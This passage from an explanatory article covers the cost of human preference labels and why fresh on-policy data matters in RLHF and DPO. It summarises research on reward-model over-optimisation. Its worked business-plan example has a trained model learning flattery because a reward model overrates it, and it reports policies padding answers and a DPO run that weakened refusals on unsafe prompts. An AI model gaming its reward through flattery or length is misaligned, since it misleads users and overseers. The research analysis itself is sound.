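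Zhu and Kang's two case studies assume a price of $100 for each piece of data. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about 140,000 training samples and $500,000 of computing. If people had labelled those samples at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. MiniMax didn't publish what it actually spent on labelling. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 annotations and $360 of computing. Zhu and Kang point out that even if their assumed price were ten times too high, the data would still cost more than the computing in both cases.

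A price of $100 is plausible for an hour of expert work but far too high for a quick choice between two chatbot answers. Labeling MiniMax-M1's samples at $3.75 each would have cost $525,000, about as much as the computing. Both projects also trained on problems with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about the cost of human preferences.

OpenAI's internal forecasts give a more direct clue. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports that they put spending on acquiring training data at $500 million for the year. That figure covers training data of all kinds and is a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

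No laboratory is known to have published what it pays for human comparisons of its own models' answers. To calculate this, an outsider would need to know how many comparisons the laboratory bought for each model, the price per comparison, and the share that used answers from the current model. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that even the balance between human and AI judgments used for the latest models is unknown.

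### Costs outside the invoice

The vendor's bill doesn't include the time of the buyer's own staff, who have to write the instructions, settle difficult cases, check each delivery and test whether the new labels have improved the model. Suppose four engineers, who each cost $300,000 a year, work full-time on this during a six-week contract. Their time costs about $138,000, nearly three quarters of the vendor's price for one round in the worked example. Splitting the same labels over five rounds would leave the vendor's bill unchanged, but the team would have to do much of this work five times.

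If the team discards a fifth of the labels it buys, each usable comparison costs $4.69 instead of $3.75. A buyer who signs several short contracts with different vendors may pay for the poor early weeks with each one. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of this data never contributes to a final model, and treats the waste as a normal cost of doing business. Many contracts also forbid the buyer, by default, to release what it makes with the data, so the next team has to buy its own.

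The financial cost of delay is harder to estimate. While labellers work on a batch, the team can train on old labels, work on something else or wait. The cheapest option depends on how much the new labels would have helped.

Some savings on labels come at the workers' expense and may later reduce the quality the buyer gets. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor had ended a large project for Meta on which thousands of contractors were working. Many had recently heard that it would last until the end of the year. More than 5,000 people had worked on the project at its peak, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, and contractors then received offers of similar work at $16 an hour, five dollars less than before. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but wouldn't say which details were wrong.

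Dzieza heard similar stories. One of Mercor's contractors, a former journalist whom the article calls Katya, had been writing rubrics for two days when her project stopped, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less, and in the same amount of time she also had to find requests that the model failed at. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed described demands going up while pay and time limits went down, though contented workers may have had less reason to talk to a reporter about their working conditions.

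Cancellations probably waste some of the buyer's money too. Labellers need training and practice, and when a project ends overnight and its workers leave, new labellers have to gain the same experience for the next one.

Tight time limits can lower the quality of the labels. In the union survey, more than half of the workers who had a target time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a television writer, turned off the monitoring software and worked unpaid to stay within the limit, so the recorded hours understated the hours worked. Another, a retail expert, had her time for each task cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her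 write the requests meant to defeat a model, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written. The vendors forbid using chatbots this way because the client is paying for human expertise.

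## Why do labels on other text work less well?

Training changes what the model writes, so one large set of comparisons becomes less useful for later versions, even though reusing it would avoid most of these costs. In RLHF, the reward model then scores answers unlike any that people judged, and it can score them badly. DPO has no separate reward model, but training on text the current model would rarely write can make the preferred answers less likely.

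### How a small error takes over

Suppose a user asks a model to assess a business plan. A plain answer summarises the plan, a good one points out its main weakness, and a flattering one calls it brilliant. The starting model rarely gives flattering answers, so the labelled comparisons contain few of them, and the reward model has wrongly learned to score flattery highly.

The exact solution to the RLHF objective makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

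With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the plain answer's weight by $e^0 = 1$, the good answer's by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and the flattering answer's by $e^6 \approx 403$. The weights become 0.70, 2.14 and 4.03, and dividing each by their total of 6.88 gives the new shares.

| Answer | Share before | True value | Reward-model score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Good | 29% | 1 | 1 | 31% |
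| Flattering | 1% | −1 | 3 | 59% |

The mean reward-model score rises from 0.32 to 2.07, while the mean true value falls from 0.28 to −0.28. If the reward model had scored flattery correctly, the same training would have raised the true value to 0.75.

A test on the starting model's answers would barely reveal the problem. About 20 of every 1,000 comparisons between those answers pair a flattering answer with a non-flattering one, compared with about 485 of every 1,000 for the trained model. The reward model therefore picks the wrong winner in about 2% of the starting model's comparisons and 49% of the trained model's. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference in accuracy a reward-model generalization gap. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a weighted prediction problem, in which an error on an answer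 counts in proportion to how much more common that answer has become after training. Here, an error on a flattering answer counts about 59 times as much as before.

Real reward models make similar mistakes. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), one reward model learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Meta collected new labels for each round of Llama 2 to guard against such mistakes.

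Sampling new text doesn't by itself fix the reward model's error. PPO samples new answers throughout training, many of them flattering, but the reward model still gives each flattering answer a score of 3. A person or a more reliable judge has to compare those answers with better ones.

Finding 485 useful comparisons in the old text would mean labelling about 24,500 pairs. At $3.75 each, they would cost about $92,000, compared with $3,750 for 1,000 fresh pairs. This comparison exaggerates the saving if flattery is easy to recognise, because the original 20 comparisons might then be enough to correct the reward model. But a real policy can develop several bad habits at once, and a team can't search the old text for habits it hasn't anticipated.

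### Over-optimisation

$\beta$ sets the penalty for leaving the starting point, which controls how much damage the error does. These are the results for the same three answers at different values of $\beta$.

| | Flattering share | Mean reward-model score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 4% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 12% | 0.82 | 0.35 |
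| $\beta = 0.5$ | 59% | 2.07 | −0.28 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 99% | 2.98 | −0.98 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward-model score keeps rising, but the true value rises a little and then falls sharply. Training past the peak in true value is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Tracing this curve with human judges would take a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they kept a tenth of these for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, optimised a policy against each proxy, and measured how the gold score changed.

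They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In both, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, so halving $b$ doubles both the gain at the peak and the distance the policy can move before its answers start getting worse.

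Gao and his co-authors chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and the RL formula fails very close to the starting point. But they settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$. More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though no simple formula described the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

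Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to the reward model's failures on text unlike its training text. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better. Random noise in the proxy's scores can't easily explain the fall, because under simple assumptions, choosing answers by a noisy score still improves them, only by less than the score suggests.

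Their RL formula also gives a prediction for fresh labels. Suppose a team divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one. Adding up the $k$ gains gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

so the rounds add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. Moving from one round to two helps as much as moving from four to eight, which requires four more rounds of labelling. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up, neither of which they tested. A later simulation, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), also found less over-optimisation with repeated rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three.

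Buying more labels on the old text has diminishing returns too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by only about 12%. At $3.75 each, the labelling bill goes from $37,500 to $375,000.

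The shape of this curve is uncertain, because plain $\log M$ fitted some of the experiments just as well. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. The starting policy wrote all the answers that the judge compared, and the theory assumes that earlier results don't affect the choice of later pairs. The slow growth therefore applies to labels on the starting policy's text, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection and human labels to future work.

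### How DPO can make preferred answers rarer

DPO trains directly on the comparisons, so it has no separate reward model that could be inaccurate. Its weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Each score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its starting probability.

Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 10% to 5% and that of the rejected answer from 1% to 0.01%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gap grows from 0 to $0.5 \times (\log 0.5 - \log 0.01) \approx 1.96$, and the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the model now gives the preferred answer half as often. Almost six percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, and the loss for this pair doesn't control which ones.

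*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of preferred answers. This can be harmless if the answers that become more likely are equally good. But on tasks such as mathematics, few answers are correct, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test prompts as well as training prompts, so memorising the training pairs does not fully explain it.

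One cause is rejected answers that the model would almost never write. After the two answers in a pair diverge, each token in the rejected answer follows text that appears only in that answer, and there training only lowers the probability of the rejected token. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the rejected answer used the third, lowering that token's log-probability also raises the scores of the other two, and raises the more likely one more. One large training step changes the probabilities to 78%, 21.5% and 0.2%, so the second token loses more than seven percentage points while the rejected token loses less than one.

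If the rejected token is instead the common one, a step of the same size gives about 57%, 42% and 1%, so the second token gains. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the harmful case, where the rejected token is already unlikely, the squeezing effect. It argues that this effect partly explains why on-policy DPO often does better, since a model's own rejected answers are usually ones it considers likely. As a remedy that needs no new labels, the thesis proposes extending the earlier imitation training so that the rejected answers are no longer so unlikely when DPO begins.

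Displacement can also happen when the two answers are too similar. Razin and his colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" became much more likely. DPO moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. Because "No" and "Never" are both negative, most of their shared meaning cancels out, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or even opposite word.

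For longer answers, they measured similarity with a score built from the model's internal vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where the first term measures how far the two sums point the same way. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-judged comparisons, training on the pairs with the highest scores made preferred answers much less likely, and training on the lowest-scoring pairs made them more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

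The most worrying result in "Unintentional Unalignment" came from training a model on its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, an automated judge preferred refusals, and the model was then trained on these preferences with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the comparison was between similar answers, like "No" and "Never". The refusal rate did not drop this way when the model was trained on human-labelled answers from a range of other models, or on only the 5% of its own pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores.

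The squeezing effect is a reason to train on the model's own answers, but two of those answers can be very similar, and similar pairs can cause displacement. A model that has already learned to refuse will often write two refusals, and comparing them teaches it little about when to refuse. Fresh pairs are most useful when the model is likely to write both answers and the answers differ in a way that matters.

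Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) give further evidence in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that training on one answer can change the likelihood of others. After one training step on a single comparison, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the theory predicts. After a step on a whole dataset, many preferred answers became less likely. The researchers attribute this partly to interactions between answers with related meanings.

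Sometimes displacement is what a developer wants. Suppose people compare answers that are half detail and half padding with answers that are all padding. They prefer the half-and-half answers, and the model learns to favor detail. If all-detail, half-and-half and all-padding answers each start at a third, training might move them to 67%, 24% and 9%. The preferred answer has become rarer because the model now writes more all-detail answers, which are better but weren't in the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with this structure to explain how DPO can improve a model while making both answers in its training pairs less likely. The same extrapolation would be a mistake if people actually liked a balance of detail and padding.

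Changing the loss is another option. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquareDPO, a version of DPO that resists displacement without new comparisons.

### What the old text has to cover

Song and colleagues also worked out how much ground a fixed dataset must cover. They assume that the answers in it came from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For DPO to be sure of finding a good policy, there must be a reasonably small number $C$ such that

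$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \qquad \text{for every prompt } x,\ \text{answer } y \text{ and policy } \pi$$

Global coverage requires that no policy training might produce is more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model to write any given answer. This is extremely demanding because, for any answer, training might produce a policy that always writes it, so the reference model would have to give every possible answer a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, so $C$ would have to be at least that large.

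A counterexample shows how DPO can fail when the reference model can't write every possible answer. Suppose the reference model can write only two of three possible answers, and DPO learns scores for those two that are each 0.05 too low. With $\beta = 0.5$, both probabilities end up about 9.5% below their correct values, and the missing 9.5% goes to the third answer. The KL divergence from the reference is then infinite, but DPO can't detect this because it never samples from the new policy.

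RLHF with PPO needs a weaker condition because it measures the KL penalty on the current policy's own answers. The penalty rises immediately if the policy moves towards text the reference model would hardly write. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, changing the policy can raise the reward by at most $2R$, so the best policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R/\beta$. The inequality therefore has to hold only for policies within that distance of the reference, a condition called local coverage. The required $C$ may be far smaller, though it can still be large.

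Both methods in this comparison use the same existing human labels, but only PPO trains on newly generated text. Song et al. used this difference to design HyPO, a hybrid that adds to DPO a KL penalty calculated on new, unlabelled answers. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO's output beat the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. HyPO also stayed closer to the starting model. Newly generated text can therefore solve part of the problem without more human labels.

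The KL penalty can't correct a reward model that is wrong about the new text. In the business-plan example, the KL divergence after training is only 2.2, well below the limit of $2 \times 3/0.5 = 12$. Yet flattery is 59 times as common as before, and the reward model's root-mean-square error has grown from 0.4 to 3.1.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where each round also brings fresh labels. Each round of training moves the policy closer to the best one, so labels on its next answers are more informative. To get within an error of $\varepsilon$, a method using only the starting model's answers needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. On-policy DPO can need as few as about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $C$ is now a related measure of coverage. If $C = 1{,}000$ in both cases and $\varepsilon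 = 0.1$, the first method needs 100,000 comparisons and on-policy DPO about 2,300, ignoring constants.

Savings in practice could be much smaller, because the proof assumes a simplified model and a judge who makes random errors but has no systematic bias. It also requires roughly $C$ comparisons in the first batch. In the same analysis, two rounds could be enough if the model's own answers are mixed with a carefully designed set chosen before training.

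Experiments only partly support the coverage explanation. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies on fresh text and on fixed datasets, starting from the same comparisons. Both kinds of policy over-optimised, but those trained on fresh text reached a higher peak. The team found that wider coverage alone did not convincingly explain the difference. However, they tested the variety of answers in the data, which isn't quite the same as the ratio in Song and colleagues' theorem.

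### When old labels go further

All these problems become less serious if the policy stays close to its starting point. In the business-plan example, training with $\beta = 2$ improved the answers even though the reward model was badly wrong about flattery. But the true value reached only 0.35, compared with the 0.75 a correct reward model would have allowed at $\beta = 0.5$. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy from going as far past the peak, but it didn't produce a better policy at any given distance from the start. They warned that this could depend on their training settings.

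A team can also choose how far to move its model based on how many labels it has. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving the model less than this wastes some of the labels, and moving it further risks over-optimisation. A team that plans only a modest change may therefore need only one batch of labels.

Keeping a policy close to its reference model isn't a complete safeguard. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained DPO policies with different values of $\beta$ and scored their answers with several reward models. Contrary to the usual expectation, higher values produced answers more like the reward models' training text, yet the reward models disagreed more about them. The study links the greater disagreement to the answers becoming less varied.

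The other way to need fewer fresh labels is to use a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested an automated judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 new answers from a small language model, the judge's average estimate stayed between 4 and 6 percentage points below the true accuracy, and the policy did not learn to inflate the judge's scores. All of these answers could be checked against an answer key, so the result may not apply to judgments of tone or taste.

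## How much does on-policy data help?

Training a model on its own recent outputs has helped a lot in some experiments, barely helped in others, and made the model worse in a few. In nearly all of these experiments, another model rather than a person judged the new outputs.

### Fresh text, old comparisons

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of fresh text without adding new information about preferences. They took four public datasets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two models' answers. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original choices, used it to relabel every pair, and treated its preferences as the truth, much as Gao and colleagues had done with their gold reward model.

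The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model. Then, at each step, the current policy wrote two new answers, the preference model chose between them, and the policy trained on that choice. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two answers' scores towards a fixed target. The online policy trained on new text, but all its information about the judge's preferences came from the original pairs.

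The team compared online and offline policies that had moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, and used the 11-billion-parameter model to judge their answers to 2,048 prompts. At equal KL divergence, the online policies were generally better. Their best results were also higher than the offline policies' best on all four datasets, with a larger lead on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because the team tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline method but only one setting for the online method.

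This result was not guaranteed. In most reinforcement learning, a policy gets new rewards from the environment each time it acts. Here, the rewards for new answers came from a model trained on old comparisons, which became less accurate as the policy's answers grew less like those in the comparisons.

### Five explanations for the gap

An online policy keeps changing, so it meets a wider range of answers than a fixed dataset holds, but this variety seems to explain little of online training's advantage. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them to train a new policy offline. The new policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary offline data, although the same pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run step for step. The Chatbot Arena votes were a probable exception, since there the shuffled data came close to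 matching online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so answers can be slightly out of date without losing their value.

To test whether the original answers were too poor, the team replaced them with pairs of much better answers generated by the finished online policy and labeled by the large preference model. A policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and stayed far below the online policy that had generated them.

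Preference models were also better than policies at telling good answers from bad. They matched the large model's choices on 70–90% of the training pairs. Offline policies can also classify pairs, by comparing their scores for the two answers, but their accuracy peaked at about 70%. Their lower accuracy didn't matter much, because offline policies that classified more accurately didn't write noticeably better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers even though they classified the original pairs no better than chance.

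Changing the loss made more difference. The team replaced IPO with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair. Online training still led on two datasets, but offline training did as well or slightly better on the Chatbot Arena votes. With this loss, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as online training, so the variety of the data could explain most of the gap between online and offline training.

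Finally, Tang and colleagues tried larger policies, from 770 million parameters up to 11 billion. On two of three tasks, the larger policies trained on shuffled online data closed much of the gap with online training. Policies trained on the ordinary offline data closed the gap more slowly, and the team couldn't tell whether they would ever close it completely.

Offline training worked better with text close to the starting model's own. Pairing the starting model's answers with answers from an online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing the online policy's answers from steps 800 and 4,000, although both kinds of pair had a clear difference in quality. The original datasets were also hard to improve on. The team had fine-tuned the starting model on all the answers in them, so it was already likely to write similar text. That step takes computer time but no new labels, and it resembles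 what Rafailov and colleagues recommended for reusing public datasets with DPO.

Tang and colleagues ran all this on T5 models, which were already old in 2024, and warned that stronger models might behave differently.

### When the best answers are rare

Suppose a model's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 40, and people prefer shorter ones. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the shorter of two random answers averages about 177 words. A model trained to imitate the shorter answer in each of a fixed set of pairs will end up averaging about 177 words, however many times it repeats the training. If it instead writes new pairs for each round, and the standard deviation stays at 40, its average falls to about 87 words after five rounds. The later rounds require new answers but no new human feedback, because the preference for shorter answers doesn't change.

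Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran very similar experiments in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They trained reward models on comparisons decided by length, then used them to train policies with PPO. In one task, the best answers were the shortest, which the starting model rarely wrote. In another, the best answers were of average length for the dataset. A third task also rewarded short answers, but 95% of the answers used to train its reward model had been cut short, making them unlike the starting model's usual text.

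The team varied how fresh the text was by changing how many answers PPO collected at a time. Each update used 64 answers. When PPO collected 64, every update used new text. When it collected 256, the last of the four updates used text from a policy three updates old. Fresher text gave better results in both tasks that rewarded short answers, and the gap in reward-model scores was wider in the task whose reward model was trained mostly on shortened text. Freshness made almost no difference when average-length answers were best.

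In the experiment, a machine scores the text immediately. The result shows why developers sample continuously during PPO, but it isn't evidence that human labels lose their value just as fast.

Reusing answers also worked, up to a point. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to its built-in safeguard against learning from answers whose probability has changed too much. A simpler method, which draws several answers and imitates the best, improved when it used each batch twice but got worse with heavy reuse.

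DPO also benefited from on-policy data. One version sampled several answers from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. It beat both offline DPO and PPO in the tasks that rewarded short answers, but all the methods performed similarly in the average-length task.

The same pattern appeared on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy earned higher scores from the benchmark's gold reward model when it trained on fresher text, under both algorithms tested. Tajwar and colleagues also cite evidence that the answers labelled as preferred tend to be much longer than those models initially write. If so, a lot of ordinary preference training resembles the tasks where fresh text helped.

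Kim and colleagues, in their analysis of sampling quality, give a theoretical reason for the pattern. DPO gets no direct signal about answers missing from its data, so a good answer that is missing can stay rare in the model's output. New rounds of sampling shift the data towards answers the improved policy has only recently become able to write. But this works only if the starting model sometimes writes something worth preferring.

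### Models that learned more from other models' text

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that some models did worse when trained on their own text than on text from other models. They trained each model with two rounds of DPO, taking the answers in each round either from the model itself or from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' answers. PairRM, an automated judge, labelled both kinds of pair in place of people, so a round on the model's own text used new text and new machine labels.

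The table gives each model's percentage win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates are corrected for length because automated judges tend to favour long answers.

| Training text | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models' | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Its own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
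| Other models', then other models' | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models', then its own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Its own, then other models' | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Its own, then its own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained about three times as much from training on its own text as on other models' text, and it kept benefiting from its own text in the second. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on other models' text and then its own, but only 22.2% in the reverse order. Two rounds on its own text left it slightly worse than one round on other models' text. Phi-2 got worse in its first round on its own text, and nothing helped it much.

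Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, preference injection, a model rarely writes answers that the judge would rate highly, so it learns little from comparing its own answers and needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good answers, so it gains more from high-quality pairs, including its own. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved to the second after a round of training on other models' text. This is plausible because the Llama-3 version had already been through Meta's preference training, whereas Zephyr began as an SFT model.

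To separate the effect of the text's quality from that of its source, the team also trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, these answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback and 5.6 for Zephyr's own text. After a first round on UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own text. In that second round, good text from a different model therefore gave about two thirds of the gain that Zephyr's own text did. Without the correction for length, the two sources did equally well, each producing a win rate of about 37%.

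The theory also gives developers a test to run before training. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two answers from the model with each of two from the existing dataset. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should train on them. At the start, Llama-3's answers won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round of training on other models' text, Zephyr's answers won 66%. All these figures fit the results in the table.

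Zephyr was an exception. After a round of training on its own text, it won 58% of the comparisons, but the next round helped more when it used other models' text. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of the time after correction for length. The corrected figure would put Zephyr back in the first stage, which suggests that a judge's bias toward long answers can make the test give the wrong result.

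With human judges, 250 prompts would need 1,000 comparisons, which would cost $3,750 at the rate in the earlier example. That sample should be large enough to distinguish a 40% share from a 62% one, and the cost is small to take on before ordering tens of thousands of labels on a model's own text.

The stage account also fitted Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, which did better with other models' text in every comparison. With a different training loss, however, Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when a round on its own text followed one on other models' text. The same order had worked very well for Zephyr under DPO.

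### How good the preferred answers are

A model's own answers and other models' answers usually differ in quality as well as origin. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to sort answers by quality before training an 8-billion-parameter model on them. When the preferred answers were the best available, the quality of the rejected ones made little difference, and AlpacaEval win rates stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When the rejected answers were always the worst available, improving the preferred ones raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%.

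They then mixed in some on-policy data, using the model's own answers as the rejected ones. With good preferred answers, a 10% share of on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share did no better. With poor preferred answers, a 10% share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The small share of on-policy data was useful mainly when the rest of the data was already good. In the better dataset, adding it also lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by about two points.

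Pan and colleagues went further and drew every rejected answer from the current policy while keeping the preferred answers fixed. No judge looked at the new answers. In this arrangement DPO does almost the same thing as ordinary imitation of the preferred answers. Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and at the start of training it gives the two equal weight. When the rejected answers come from the policy itself, their contribution averages out to nothing:

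$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

$\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The policy's probabilities always add up to one, so no change can raise them all. Pushing down answers in proportion to how often the policy writes them therefore has no effect on average, which leaves only the push towards the preferred answers. As training goes on, the weights come to differ slightly, which mostly adds a mild pull towards the reference model.

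The experimental results were consistent with this. On UltraFeedback prompts, this kind of DPO reached 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation. On a smaller dataset, it reached 19.0%, compared with 18.7%. Generating new answers and automatically treating them as bad adds little, so much of the value of new answers probably comes from having a judge find the better ones.

Placing a model's own answers on only one side of the comparison can also do harm. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, tested data in which half the answers were the model's own. Results were much worse when those answers were all on the preferred side or all on the rejected side than when both sides contained a mixture. The study suggests that, with one-sided data, the model learns to recognise who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found a "minimal" gap between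 DPO on a model's own text and DPO on other models' text, and its best results came from a balanced combination of the two.

*Tulu 3* (2024) found no advantage for on-policy data in a comparison of PPO and DPO. DPO trained directly on a preference dataset, while PPO trained the model on its own new answers to the same prompts, scored by a reward model trained on that dataset. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one for DPO, or 14 times as much machine time. The team hadn't tuned the reward model and thought PPO could do better with more work.

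An earlier test on UltraFeedback gave a similar result. On average, the SFT model scored 55.7, the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5, and standard DPO scored 55.2. A version of DPO that adjusts for answer length scored 57.3, so the choice of loss mattered more here than whether the data was on-policy.

They also regenerated the answers and labels in several public datasets with an automated pipeline, and DPO did better with the new versions. This is some evidence for replacing old data, but the answers and the source of the labels both changed, so it can't show how much each contributed.

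A more recent study, *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), concludes that a model's own text works better, though its results are less decisive than that conclusion. The researchers trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, in seven European languages. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences chose the pairs for DPO. The researchers then repeated the process with answers from Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model. Aya's text improved EuroLLM by at most 1.7 points on a set of language tasks, while EuroLLM's own text improved it by up to 3.6.

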